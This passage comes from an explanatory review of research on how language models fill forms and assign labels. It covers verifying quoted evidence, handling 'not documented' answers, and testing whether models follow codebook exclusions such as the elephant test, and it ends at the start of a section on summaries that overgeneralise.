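- **"Not documented" option:** The field for rude staff can be yes, no or not documented, so the model need not treat silence as a denial.
- **Evidence field:** The model copies a supporting sentence before it gives the label. A program can look for that sentence in the message, and the model has it in view when it chooses the label.

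Offering an escape value does not guarantee that the model will use it. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tests models on labelling attributes of well-known people, such as their occupation. If a text about a famous actor gives no evidence of an occupation, the correct label is "cannot_determine", and "actor" is unsupported even though it is true. The three models recognised 93 to 99 percent of the people. They never chose a remembered label when the text contradicted it, but they did choose remembered labels when the text gave no evidence.

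A one-sentence reminder about namesakes eliminated these errors, and so did hiding the names, although both safeguards had drawbacks, mainly for gender labels. This counts against the strongest version of the format argument, because the reminder worked where the escape value alone had not. Unlike "do not invent", though, the reminder addressed a particular mistake.

### Field by field or the whole document at once

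Another way to detect answers produced only to fill a field is to have the model read the document twice. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, tried this on scanned invoices with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. With the Hunter prompt, the model looks for the value of a particular field. With the Mapper prompt, it scans the whole document and lists the values it finds for the target fields.

Kumar expects Mapper to overlook values that are not prominent, and Hunter to invent values for absent fields because it must fill every field. If both return the same value, it is more likely to be correct. If they return different values, the document may be ambiguous. If only Hunter returns a value, Hunter may have invented it.

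A classifier combines 40 measurements, including this comparison, token probabilities, the sharpness of the image and the confidence score from the OCR program, which turns the scan into text. Kumar trained it on 1,072 fields and tested it on 267. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct value scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An uninformative score would have an AUC of 0.5.

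| Source of the confidence score | AUC |
|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | 0.692 |
| Average token probability | 0.705 |
| Agreement among five Hunter runs | 0.744 |
| Classifier without Mapper | 0.911 |
| Full classifier | 0.928 |

Repeating the same question five times helped little, which makes sense if the question itself causes the error. Adding Mapper raised the AUC by less than two points, but it reduced the error rate among accepted values, averaged over all possible cut-offs, from 0.065 to 0.043.

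Kumar reports a headline accuracy of 99.1 percent on the 80 percent of fields with the highest scores, compared with 73.3 percent on all fields. These figures can't both be right, because if only 73.3 percent of all values are correct, accuracy on the top 80 percent could be at most 73.3 / 80, or about 92 percent, even with a perfect ranking. The abstract instead gives 99.1 percent as the accuracy in the "top confidence band", which is possible if that band holds no more than about 74 percent of the fields.

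The experiment also doesn't count how often Hunter invented a value for an absent field, although that tendency was the reason for the design. Much of the classifier's success came from measuring the quality of the scan. The OCR measurements alone reached an AUC of 0.896, compared with 0.828 for the agreement measurements alone. A shop with typed messages would have no OCR measurements, so it could only compare the model's answers. It could first ask for an open list of the problems a customer describes, then ask about each label separately, and have a person check any label that appears only in the second answer.

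### Silence and denial in hospital notes

The set of permitted answers can also matter more than the wording of the question. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, tested this on discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a database of US hospital records. For each note, the model filled in 17 flags, such as cognitive impairment and fall risk, with "yes", "no" or "not documented". It also chose one or more of 47 tags for the reason for admission and named one as the main reason.

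Murin wrote three prompts for the same form. One described the task in prose, one told the model to quote the relevant passages first, and one was a questionnaire. Murin tested all three on two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with as little randomness as possible and no reasoning before the answer.

Because "not documented" is the right answer for most flags, two prompts would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

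κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. If two prompts agree on 90 percent of notes and chance alone would give 80 percent, kappa is 0.1 / 0.2, or 0.5.

The median kappa between prompts was 0.69 for the small model and 0.68 for the full one. On 6,500 notes, the small model's answers differed between prompts 24,523 times. Of these differences, 68.6 percent were between "no" and "not documented", 29.4 percent between "yes" and "not documented", and only 1.9 percent between "yes" and "no". The answers mostly matched on whether a note reported a problem, and most of the differences were over whether the note ruled the problem out or never mentioned it.

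When Murin merged "no" and "not documented", the number of disagreements fell to 7,688, and the median kappa rose to 0.81 for the small model and 0.91 for the full one. Merging categories can raise agreement in any classification task, and Murin relabelled the old answers instead of asking a new yes-or-no question. But the size of the change shows that a third option has a drawback. Although it gives the model a truthful answer when the note doesn't mention something, it also adds a distinction that the model applies inconsistently. Murin suggests asking in a separate field whether the note mentions the matter at all. A shop that only counts complaints could merge the two answers.

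The main admission tag depended more on the model than on the prompt.

| What changed | Notes with a different main tag |
|---|---|
| Prompt, full GPT-5.4 | 11–12% |
| Prompt, small GPT-5.4 | 26–32% |
| Model size, same prompt | 46–48% |

Only the full model supports the usual summary of this result, that changing the model alters nearly half of the tags and changing the wording alters about one in eight. The comparison also probably understates the effect of wording, because an automated procedure had rewritten the questionnaire before the main test to remove systematic disagreements with the other two prompts. In the notes used for the revision, rewording alone reduced the targeted disagreements from 547 to 75.

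The three prompts differed in structure as well as phrasing, so the result only partly supports the argument for changing the format. On the small model, the prose prompt produced an average of 1.83 tags per note, the quote-first prompt 1.62 and the questionnaire 1.49. Asking for quotes or separate answers may therefore reduce the number of labels. However, Murin measured agreement rather than accuracy, and two prompts can agree on a wrong answer, so the results don't show which average was closest to the truth.

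### How often models fill in blank fields

Two benchmarks published in 2026, both named ExtractBench, test how well models fill in forms from documents. The earlier one, by Ferguson and colleagues at Contextual AI, counts values entered in blank fields separately from omissions. The later one is by Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) at LlamaIndex, which sells extraction software. It has 370 documents and treats a field missing from the output as null.

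Suppose a form has ten fields, four of them blank. A model copies the six values correctly but invents a value for one of the blank fields. Under LlamaIndex's rules, nine of the ten entries are correct, including three correct nulls, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.9. The model invented values for a quarter of the blank fields, yet it gets the same score as if it had left all four blank and missed one real value. Ferguson and colleagues' method separates these two errors, but their published pass rates combine them. Neither benchmark reports how often models invent values for blank fields.

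LlamaIndex describes invented values as the characteristic error on dense documents, which have many labels, blanks and checkboxes. F1 on these documents ranged from 54.4 to 95.5 percent across 14 systems, even though the general-purpose models were instructed to use null for absent fields. F1 also falls when a system misreads a value or returns nothing for a document, so 100 minus F1 is not a hallucination rate. LlamaIndex's own product scored highest.

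*From Handwriting to Structured Data* (2026) tested models on handwritten forms with medical content. Most models identified at least 85 percent of the empty fields. The best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, identified 93 percent and filled in the other 7 percent. On a form with 40 empty fields, that is about three invented values, compared with about six for a model at 85 percent. Poor handwriting may explain some of these errors, so the rate could be lower for typed text.

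### Matching quotations to the source

If models still fill in blank fields when null is allowed, someone has to check the values. The cheapest check is to ask for a word-for-word quotation with every label and have a program search for it:

1. Look for the exact quotation in the source.
2. If that fails, remove harmless differences from both texts, such as capital letters, curly quotation marks, extra spaces and list bullets, and search again.
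3. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, check that its parts appear in the source in the same order.
4. If it still does not match, delete the label or send it to a person.

The second and third steps follow *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical claims. It ignores fragments shorter than ten characters and requires at least two longer ones, because short fragments could match almost anywhere.

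These steps prevent many false alarms. In *VetScore* (2026), a test of answers to veterinary questions, 93 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's quotations matched exactly, compared with 80 percent for GPT-5.4 and 42 percent for Mistral Small 4. Allowing for ellipses raised GPT-5.4's match rate to 93 percent. Most quotations that still didn't match were faithful paraphrases or differed only in formatting.

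The method also works on a large scale. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) checked 5,427,588 quotations about plants and animals and found 90.12 percent of them in the source text. Many of the rest were real quotations that the check missed. About 246,000 came from a part of the record that the program did not search, and others failed because the database stored quotation marks differently.

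A failed match should have a consequence. *OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a system that checks whether earlier papers undermine a new paper's claim to be original. If the model answers that an earlier paper does but gives no matching quotation to support this, the program changes the verdict to "cannot_refute".

Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) give the clearest before-and-after figures in *From Judgments to Issues*. They used DeepSeek V3 to extract legal references from Italian tax judgments, and a program to check them. The program searches the judgment for the reference's text, then for a standard identifier of the same law or case, and finally for its number with the right year within 100 characters. The model produced 264 references from 50 judgments, and 31 of them were invented. The program removed 29 of those and 7 of the 233 valid ones, which cut the share of invented references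 from 11.7 to 0.9 percent. The two invented references that remained combined a number and year found in the judgment with the wrong court.

A match proves only that the words are in the source. Two tax-law experts found about 27 percent of the remaining references irrelevant to the legal issue the model had attached them to, although most of them appeared in the judgment. An exact quotation can also mislead. "Want a refund" matches part of "I do not want a refund, just a new vase", so the prompt should ask for whole sentences.

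### A second pass by a model

A real quotation may still not support its label, so this needs a separate check. A second request to a model can do this at scale. It should include the quotation and the label's definition, and ask whether the quotation meets the definition. Leaving out the first model's explanation keeps a persuasive argument from influencing the verdict.

*Beyond fabrication* (2026) shows how lenient such a verifier can be. The researchers checked numbers in papers written by AI research agents against their sources. Of 53 claims that humans could not trace to the right source, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 19, or 36 percent. All 19 were among the 47 claims that used a real number from the wrong source, such as a standard deviation presented as a mean. The model rejected all six claims outside that group. Misplaced numbers like these are similar to real quotations under the wrong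 label.

Combining the model with an exact matching program worked better. In a separate test set, 91 of the 102 claims the model accepted were traceable. Of the 52 that the program also accepted, 51 were. But the two together certified only 54 percent of the traceable claims, compared with 97 percent for the model alone. *Beyond fabrication* therefore recommends letting the program approve what it can and using the model to sort the rest for human review. The second stage of DEPTH, in which the model rechecked its own labels, made only a modest difference.

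### Restricting the permitted labels

A program can reject any label that is not on the list, either while the model is writing or afterwards. Piccioli and colleagues checked the answers afterwards and, when one broke the rules for fields and permitted values, ran that judgment again until the output passed. Fewer than 5 percent of the answers broke the rules.

This check catches misspelled and made-up label names, but not permitted labels used in the wrong place. The Italian form allowed four types of reference, including "principle" for general legal principles. The model used this type 29 times, and 20 of those references were wrong. Twelve of these named something that was in the judgment but not a legal principle, such as the taxability of building land. The researchers added a list of 182 accepted principles to filter them out.

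Forcing a model to follow the form as it writes can also cause new failures. When Ferguson and colleagues switched six models from an ordinary prompt to structured output, the share of usable answers fell from 51 to 37 percent. All three providers rejected the résumé form as too complex or unsupported, although it had worked in 26 of 42 attempts when included in a prompt. GPT-5's pass rate on credit agreements fell from 86.9 to 70.0 percent, but GPT-5.2's pass rate on research papers rose from 6.2 to 51.0 percent. These forms were long and nested, so a list of four complaint labels should cause far less trouble.

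### A field for unwanted content

A prompt can ask the model to identify unwanted content so that a program can discard it, instead of forbidding the model to produce it. Sourcery's *On the surprising stubbornness of large language models* (2024) describes an early case. The company's code-review tool was meant to report outdated docstrings (short descriptions of what a function does), but the model kept suggesting new ones for functions that had none. Several attempts to stop this through the prompt failed. The developers then added a yes-or-no field for whether the function already had a docstring and deleted every suggestion marked "no". This nearly eliminated the problem, although the model still generated the suggestions that were deleted.

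*Don't fight your LLM, redirect it!* describes a similar problem with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The task was to list the places where a program defines an API, an interface that other programs can use. The prompt included rules such as "If the file is a test file, return nothing", but the model still listed files that only tested or used an API. The author went back to a simple prompt and added a field with five categories: test, API usage, API definition, documentation and other. Keeping only the API definitions gave exactly the right files.

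With the field, the model can give an answer it would otherwise have to suppress, as long as it labels that answer correctly. The method fails if the model puts unwanted content in the wanted category. Both accounts of it are anecdotes without error rates. For the shop, the field could record whether the customer stated a complaint or the model inferred it, and a program would delete the inferred ones. That would target the kind of unsupported inference that produced "rude staff", provided the model correctly identifies its own inferences.

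### Quote-then-label for the parcel message

The shop can combine several of these checks. For the message "The parcel came two days late. The driver apologised.", the prompt could read:

"For each complaint, copy the whole sentence that shows it, then give one of the four labels. If no sentence shows a complaint, return an empty list."

Allowing an empty list matters because otherwise a required quotation would be another field the model has to fill. If the model still returns the same three labels, a program first looks for each quotation in the source text, and a second request then checks whether the quotation meets the label's affirmative condition.

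| Label | Quotation | In the message? | Meets the condition? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late delivery | "The parcel came two days late." | Yes | Yes | Keep |
| Rude staff | "The driver apologised." | Yes | No, because it describes no disrespectful behaviour | Delete |
| Refund request | "I would like my money back." | No | Not checked | Delete |

Matching the quotations against the text is enough to remove the "refund request" label, which raises precision from 1/3 to 1/2. The second request to the model removes "rude staff" and raises precision to 1, with recall still at 1. This result depends on which quotations the model chooses. If it had copied "The parcel came two days late." as evidence of a refund request, the program would have accepted the quotation, and only the second request to the model could have caught the error. A verifier as lenient as the one in *Beyond fabrication*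 would miss some of these errors.

The program should check the refund amount separately, by looking for "20" in the message and replacing the value with null if it is not there. If the customer had written "I paid 20 euros", the number would match even though it is a price, so the model should quote the sentence for this field too.

The checks can also delete a correct label. A customer might write "I sent the vase back last week. When will the money arrive?" Neither sentence alone clearly asks for a refund, so a strict verifier could reject both as evidence. The prompt should therefore allow two or more sentences together as evidence, and someone at the shop should regularly read a sample of the deleted labels.

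## Do models apply a written exclusion or their own idea of the label?

The codebook template in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* includes exclusion rules to "prevent category leakage", the spread of a label to texts that only resemble the ones it is meant for. These rules work only if the model follows them, and the model also has an internalised concept of each label, learned in training. If the shop excludes vouchers from "refund request" but the model's concept of a refund includes them, the model has to apply the written rule over its own concept to label the text correctly.

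Halterman and Keith designed tests for this kind of conflict. They released a preprint in 2024, and *Political Analysis* published the final version in 2026. The models they tested date from 2023 and 2024 and have at most 12 billion parameters, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the tests would work on any model.

### One word with four definitions

Such conflicts are common in research because projects use the same word for different things. In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith (2025) compare four codebooks for finding protests in news reports.

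| Case | ACE | ACLED | CAMEO | Crowd Counting Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour strike | Counts | Does not count | Has its own subclass | Not coded |
| Violence by protesters | Counts | Does not count | Goes under "riot" | Counts |
| Online protest | Probably does not count | Does not count | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Minimum size | "A large number" | Three people | None | None |

A report that angry youths smashed shop windows can therefore count as a protest in one project but not in another, so no model can match all four codebooks with a single idea of a protest.

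Halterman and Keith distinguish errors that arise because the codebook does not settle a case from errors that arise because the coder misapplies a codebook that does. A better model helps only with the second kind. Human coders often expose gaps in a codebook by asking questions, such as whether strikes count, whereas a model usually returns a plausible label without asking. A test of whether a model applies a rule therefore needs a rule that leaves little room for interpretation.

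### The elephant test

The test uses the codebook on political violence in Pakistan that *When F1 Is Not Enough* later revised. Halterman and Keith added the note "This category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant" to a label's entry. They added the sentence "And we also support elephants" to the news report. They tested each addition alone, both together and neither. The model should withhold the label only when both are present.

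The table shows the correct answers and the answers from three simple strategies that do not apply the rule properly.

| Rule in codebook | Elephant in report | Correct answer | Ignore the rule | Withhold at any elephant | Withhold whenever the rule is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Assign | Assign | Assign | Assign |
| No | Yes | Assign | Assign | Withhold | Assign |
| Yes | No | Assign | Assign | Assign | Withhold |
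| Yes | Yes | Withhold | Withhold fails: assign | Withhold | Withhold |

Each of the three strategies gets three of the four answers right. If the researchers had counted the answers separately, a model that never read the rule would have scored 75 percent. They therefore gave credit only when the model got all four right for the same report, so all three strategies score zero.

Mistral-7B and Llama-8B both did poorly. Halterman and Keith plot the scores without giving exact figures, and conclude that the models were not following the codebook's specific definitions. Given a definition copied from the codebook, both models could usually name its label, and they also did well at labelling the codebook's own examples, so finding the right passage was not the main problem.

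The low scores probably overstate how often the models ignored the new rule, though. A model can pass only on reports that it labels correctly when they don't mention elephants. Mistral labelled just 49 percent of the Pakistani reports correctly with the ordinary codebook, so it could not have scored much above that even if it had followed the new rule every time. A careful human might also be unsure whether one sentence of support for elephants means that a report "discusses an elephant".

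It is also unclear how well the result carries over to ordinary exclusions. The elephant rule is easier than most, because the model only has to detect a word. But it has nothing to do with political violence, so a model might treat it as a distraction. An ordinary exclusion such as "A request for a voucher does not count" is harder to apply but makes more sense as part of a definition.

### When the name and the definition disagree

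Halterman and Keith ran two further tests that changed the label names but not the definitions. In one, they replaced the names with neutral ones such as LABEL_1. In the other, they shuffled the names so that each was attached to a different definition. In the shop example, the definition of a refund request might appear under the name "late delivery". A model that follows the definitions should do equally well in all versions, but both models did worse with neutral names and with shuffled ones.

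He and colleagues repeated these two tests in 2026 on the four models from their event-coding experiment, using 312 news examples and 15 labels. The first column of figures shows accuracy and the other two show weighted F1, so small differences between the columns mean little.

| Prompt | Original names | Neutral names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short definitions | 0.612 | 0.566 | 0.105 |
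| Definitions, examples and boundary rules | 0.619 | 0.519 | 0.081 |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.152 |
| Labelled examples without full definitions | 0.454 | 0.152 | 0.064 |

With neutral names, scores fell only slightly for the prompts that contained definitions but fell sharply for the one without them. The models could therefore work from a definition when the name was uninformative. With swapped names, every score was close to zero, as we would expect if the models went by the names. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues found the same when they attached definitions to different labels.

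The last column is hard to interpret because He and colleagues renamed the labels but left some of the original names in the instructions and definitions. The swapped version also kept the original output examples. The prompts therefore contradicted themselves, which may also explain why the boundary rules did not help in either renamed version. A rule about choosing "aid" over "mobilize" makes little sense once those names belong to other definitions.

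Halterman and Keith describe an error that shows how a label's name can override its definition. The codebook reserves "attack on state" for attacks by another country's armed forces. Mistral gave that label to a report of Taliban gunfire at an army post, which fits the everyday meaning of the words, even though its explanation included the fact that the attackers were not a state force.

The researchers also tested a codebook with 142 labels for statements in party manifestos. Its entry for support of the welfare state ends with the exclusion "This category excludes education." One manifesto promised more financial support for university students from poor families. Mistral answered "welfare" and offered "education" in brackets as an alternative. Money for poor students counts as welfare in everyday language, so the model would have had to give up a reasonable interpretation to follow the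 exclusion.

The researchers picked these cases to illustrate errors, so the cases do not show how often a model breaks a rule. The scores for individual labels in the Pakistani codebook better indicate the scale of over-labelling. Mistral assigned "government attack on civilians" about five times as often as the label applied (precision 0.09, recall 0.47), although the entry excludes attacks on combatants and violence at protests. It did far better on "drone assassination" (precision 0.93, recall 1), where the entry excludes assassinations without drones, as the name already implies.

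These scores fit the idea that models follow an exclusion more easily when the label's name also suggests it. They don't prove it, because drone strikes are also easier to recognise than attacks on civilians, and the scores don't show which exclusion the models broke on which reports.

### Removing parts of the codebook

If a model uses a codebook, removing parts of it should make the labels worse. Halterman and Keith tested this with Mistral-7B on the Pakistani reports by removing different combinations of six parts: the definition, the two clarifications, the positive and negative examples, and the output reminder.

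| Prompt | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| All six parts | 0.53 |
| Without the output reminder | 0.42 |
| Without four of the parts | 0.43 |
| Label names and definitions only | 0.20 |
| Label names only | 0.29 |

The model did best with the full codebook, so the extra text helped. But removing one line about the form of the answer hurt the results as much as removing four parts together. Adding only definitions to the label names made the results worse, which Halterman and Keith take as a possible sign that the model was not fully following the definitions.

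The experiment cannot measure the value of exclusions, because the researchers never removed the negative clarification by itself. It also covers only one model and one codebook. Short definitions did improve the labels in the event-coding experiment by He and colleagues.

### What fine-tuning changed

Training on labelled reports worked much better than any prompt. Halterman and Keith gave each model the codebook, a text and the correct label, and adjusted a small set of added weights to make that label more likely.

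| Codebook | Training texts | Mistral-7B before | Mistral-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political violence in Pakistan | 20,978 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Protests in the United States | 4,710 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Party manifestos | 8,081 | 0.15 | 0.38 |

Llama-8B improved from 0.57 to 0.81 on the first codebook and from 0.61 to 0.68 on the second. Training on the Pakistani reports took six to seven hours on one graphics card.

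Halterman and Keith tested the trained Mistral model on codebooks it had not seen, hoping it had learned to follow codebooks in general. The results were "quite poor", even after training on more than one codebook. The model had learned where particular projects draw their boundaries, but not how to follow a new set of rules. A shop that trained a model on its own messages and then changed its voucher policy would probably have to train it again.

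The paper does not report elephant test results for the trained models. These would have been useful, because a model that had only memorised the boundaries should still fail the test.

### How often a longer prompt corrects an error

*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested larger and somewhat newer models on detecting toxic language. Projects define "toxic" differently, as they do "protest". Some count any insult, while others count only attacks based on race, religion or another group identity.

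The study covers nine models released up to early 2025, ranging in size from Mistral-7B to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Each model labelled 1,000 texts from each of five collections of tweets, game chat, news comments and forum posts. The first prompt gave only the name of the concept, and longer prompts for the same texts then added a definition, four labelled examples or both.

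Two rates describe the effect of the longer prompts:

- Rescue rate = P(correct with the longer prompt | wrong with the name alone)
- Corruption rate = P(wrong with the longer prompt | correct with the name alone)

The overall rescue rate was 34.8 percent, so almost two thirds of the original errors remained. It ranged from 27.8 percent for Qwen-2.5-72B to 44.2 percent for Mistral-Small-24B, and larger models were not consistently easier to correct. Longer prompts corrected 51.8 percent of the errors that models made with a stated confidence of 60 to 70 percent, but only 20.8 percent of those made with a stated confidence above 90 percent.

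The overall rescue rate needs careful interpretation because it includes prompts in which Casanova and colleagues deliberately gave the models wrong definitions, taken from other collections. A low rescue rate on those prompts would not be evidence that models ignore instructions. The published error counts are all multiples of eight, which would fit three prompts meant to help and five with a borrowed definition.

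The other published figures allow a rough estimate for the correct definition alone. It raised average accuracy from 80.3 to 82.0 percent and changed 11.3 percent of the labels. There are only two possible labels, so every change either corrects an error or creates one:

- corrected + newly wrong = 11.3
- corrected − newly wrong = 82.0 − 80.3 = 1.7

About 6.5 percent of all labels were therefore corrected errors, and 4.8 percent were new errors. The original errors made up 19.7 percent of the labels, so the rescue rate was about 6.5 / 19.7, or 33 percent. This is close to the overall rescue rate, so the wrong definitions do not explain why so many errors remained. The corruption rate was only about 4.8 / 80.3, or 6 percent, but it applied to four times as many labels, so the net gain was small.

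Some of the remaining errors may not be the models' fault. People disagree about toxicity, and when a reference label is wrong, a model's correct answer counts as an error, though a good prompt should not change it. Casanova and colleagues repeated the analysis on a collection designed to reduce one known bias in such labels. The rescue rates were similar, between 24.9 and 38.2 percent, but other labelling errors remain possible.

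Examples worked better on two tasks unrelated to toxicity, recognising irony and telling opinions from facts. Four labelled examples corrected 45 percent of the errors there and raised average accuracy from 65.1 to 78.8 percent, while a definition raised it only to 68.5 percent. How hard an error is to correct therefore depends on the task and the kind of help as well as the model.

Correcting a model within a conversation was less effective. The researchers showed six of the models their earlier answers, then added examples, a definition and a request to reconsider, one at a time. After all three additions, the models had corrected 18.7 percent of a sample of errors, and 8.5 percent of those made with high confidence. Having the earlier answers in the conversation may have made the models more likely to repeat them. A team that revises its codebook should therefore start a new request instead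 of asking the model to reconsider its old labels.

### Measuring the model's own idea

To test whether internalised concepts affect the labels, Casanova and colleagues asked each model to describe in its own words what counts as toxic, hateful or offensive. They then used a separate program to turn this description and the collection's official definition into vectors, a and b, and measured their similarity:

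similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The value is higher when the two texts have similar meanings. The researchers averaged it over six such programs and called the result definition-specific familiarity. This measure doesn't require labelled texts, so a shop could ask several models to define "refund request" and compare their answers with the codebook definition before choosing a model.

Models with higher familiarity tended to label more accurately. After the researchers removed the average differences between collections, familiarity had a correlation of 0.41 with accuracy across 54 pairs of models and collections (95 percent confidence interval 0.15 to 0.62), which accounts for about 17 percent of the remaining variation (0.41² ≈ 0.17). Memorising the texts did not explain the accuracy, because three measures of memorisation had slightly negative correlations with it.

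The correlation persisted when the prompt contained the official definition, and was 0.53 when it also contained four examples. This supports the view that models keep their own idea of the label, since that idea should no longer matter if they had replaced it with the user's. However, the evidence is only correlational. The analysis adjusts for differences between collections but not between models, so a generally better model could both describe and label toxicity more accurately.

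### Definitions do change the number of labels

The same study contains strong evidence that models do respond to definitions. The models assigned fewer positive labels under the narrow borrowed definitions than under the broad ones.

| Borrowed definition | Scope | Labels changed | Shift in positive labels | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter hate speech | Narrow | 23.1% | −12.1 points | 88.1% |
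| Fox News hate speech | Narrow | 17.5% | −7.2 points | 90.6% |
| GameTox toxicity | Medium | 15.4% | +0.5 points | 86.5% |
| OLID offensive language | Medium | 10.9% | +5.1 points | 89.1% |
| General toxicity | Broad | 9.2% | +8.8 points | 85.0% |
| Gaming toxicity | Broad | 13.3% | +13.1 points | 88.5% |

The narrowest and broadest results differ by about 25 points. Models that applied only their own idea of toxicity would have assigned roughly the same number of labels with each definition. The choice of definition could also have a large effect on accuracy, which on the Fox News comments was 61.6 percent with the gaming definition and 78.4 percent with the Twitter one.

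Of the two narrow definitions, the Twitter definition produced the larger fall in positive labels. Both require an attack on a group's identity, but only the Twitter definition adds that insults without such a target do not count. This exclusion may explain the larger fall, but the definitions differ in other ways, and the researchers applied them to slightly different sets of texts. An exclusion did not prevent over-labelling with the gaming definition, which exempts general outbursts such as "damn!" but still produced the most positive labels.

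Casanova and colleagues also report that labelling was slightly more accurate with a wrong definition, the one from Fox News, than with the correct definitions (82.6 against 82.0 percent). This comparison is not quite fair because the first figure leaves out the Fox News comments, for which that definition is correct, and these were among the hardest texts to label.

Stated confidence stayed between 85 and 91 percent across all the definitions and was highest with the Fox News one, so it could not be used to identify the wrong definitions. A model can report high confidence that a text fits the definition it received without having any way to detect that the user supplied the wrong one.

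### Why both findings can be true

A definition can change how many texts get a label without correcting the particular mistakes that matter to the user. Suppose a model ranks four messages by how much they resemble its own idea of a refund request:

1. "Please put the 6 euros back on my card."
2. "A voucher would be fine."
3. "I sent the vase back last week. When will the money arrive?"
4. "The parcel came two days late."

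With a broad definition, the model might label all four messages. With a narrower one, it might label only the first three or the first two. But the shop wants the first and third labelled and not the second. No cut-off in this ranking gives that result, so the model has to apply the voucher rule itself.

Models may therefore follow an exclusion more easily when it removes weak examples of their own concept than when it removes strong ones. The education rule removes strong examples, because support for poor students fits the everyday sense of welfare well. The elephant rule is an extreme case, because an elephant has no bearing on how well a report fits the label.

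One result from Casanova and colleagues fits this explanation. The AUC for separating toxic from harmless texts was 0.868 with the name alone and 0.864 with the correct definition. The definition changed many labels and slightly raised accuracy, but it did not make the models better at ranking toxic texts above harmless ones. The ranking may still have changed, because two different rankings can have the same AUC.

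The explanation also has limits. About a third of the errors disappeared with a longer prompt, and some models can follow a rule that contradicts the answer they would otherwise give, as they did with the reminder about namesakes and the forbidden words in Taboo. Reasoning made gpt-oss-20b follow the rules of Taboo more often. In the rerun by He and colleagues, reasoning also gave the best scores with neutral names, but it barely helped with swapped names.

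### A test for current models

The later studies don't establish whether the models of late 2026 apply a written exclusion or their own idea of the label, which is what the elephant test examined. The study by He and colleagues reran the label-name tests but not the exclusion test, and used only small models. *When F1 Is Not Enough* includes a newer model, Gemma-4-31B, but it measured the effect of revised entries on real reports.

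When a model makes errors with a real codebook, it is hard to tell whether it failed to follow the instructions. Under the original Pakistani codebook, Gemma and Llama-3.3-70B both did worst on "Other". Because two models made the same kind of mistake, *When F1 Is Not Enough* suggests that the codebook or the reference labels may be at fault. An artificial rule avoids this problem because the researcher knows exactly when it applies.

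A new experiment could keep the four combinations from the elephant test and use three types of rule.

| Type of rule | Example for "refund request" |
|---|---|
| Agrees with everyday usage | "A complaint about a late parcel does not count." |
| Sets a policy | "A request for a voucher does not count." |
| Has nothing to do with the label | "The label does not apply if the message mentions an elephant." |

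The researchers should also test the same messages with the opposite of the policy rule, "A request for a voucher counts". A model that follows the rule would reverse its answers, while one that relies on its own idea of a refund would give the same answers under both versions and so be right exactly half the time.

For the elephant rule, the researchers should start with messages that clearly ask for a refund and that the model labels correctly without any additions. Otherwise ordinary labelling errors would look like disobedience, as they may have done for Mistral. Let d be the share of these messages from which the model withholds the label. The effect of the rule is then

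effect = (d with rule and elephant − d with elephant only) − (d with rule only − d with neither)

Suppose the model withholds the label from 90 percent of messages with both the elephant and the rule, 5 percent with only the elephant, 6 percent with only the rule and 0 percent with neither. The effect is (90 − 5) − (6 − 0), or 79 points. A model that ignores the rule or withholds the label whenever the elephant is present would score about 0. With 200 messages, the margin of error on the 90 percent figure would be about 4 points either way.

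The experiment should include a small open model as well as the leading ones, and run each with and without reasoning. Half the runs should use neutral label names, with every mention of the old names removed from the prompt. The researchers should also test the same exclusion in a short prompt and in a codebook with dozens of other rules, because a model that applies it in the short prompt may miss it in the codebook.

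If a model follows all three types of rule, including in the long codebook, the shop can reasonably rely on written exclusions. If it follows only the rules that agree with everyday usage, the shop needs another way to enforce the voucher rule, such as a separate label that lets the model identify voucher requests correctly and a program leave them out of the refund count.

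## Does asking for accuracy stop summaries from going beyond the source?

A summary has no list of permitted labels, and a prompt can't exclude every possible unsupported claim, so prompt writers may use a general reminder such as "be accurate" instead. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested such a reminder on six models in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, and five of them went beyond their sources more often with it than without it. The models are now out of date and the measure has a serious weakness, but later studies give little reason to rely on general reminders either.

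### How a paraphrase drifts

The table gives a shortened example of each of four ways a paraphrase can go beyond its source. The invented ultrasound comes from a study of hospital records by Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*. The other examples are summaries of research abstracts that Peters and Chin-Yee collected.

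| Change | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped qualifiers | Two weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes | Dulaglutide is an effective and safe treatment for young people with type 2 diabetes |
| Past tense turned into present | Drinking caffeinated coffee did not lead to significantly more early heartbeats | Drinking caffeinated coffee does not significantly increase early heartbeats |
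| Finding turned into advice | The findings have implications for government communicators | Government communicators should consider more formal designs |
| Added detail | No mention of a leg ultrasound | "Leg ultrasound negative" |

The dulaglutide summary leaves out the doses, the placebo and the 26-week limit, and adds that the drug is safe, which the authors' conclusion did not mention. The coffee example has a smaller change, from "did not", which describes the people in the study, to "does not", which can be read as a claim about coffee drinkers in general.

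Some of these errors are easier to find than others. Searching the hospital record would show that the ultrasound was invented. But the coffee summary uses almost the same words as its source, so a check for words that aren't in the source would miss the change.

### Faithfulness rates from 2020 to 2026

In 2020, Maynez and colleagues checked one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles for content that the articles did not support. They found it in 73 to 79 percent of the summaries from four models. They also found it in 77 percent of the sentences written by BBC journalists, because these were introductions to the articles and often gave facts that the rest of the text did not repeat. The models had trained on such introductions, so they had probably learned to add information, but more than 90 percent of the outside information they added was wrong.

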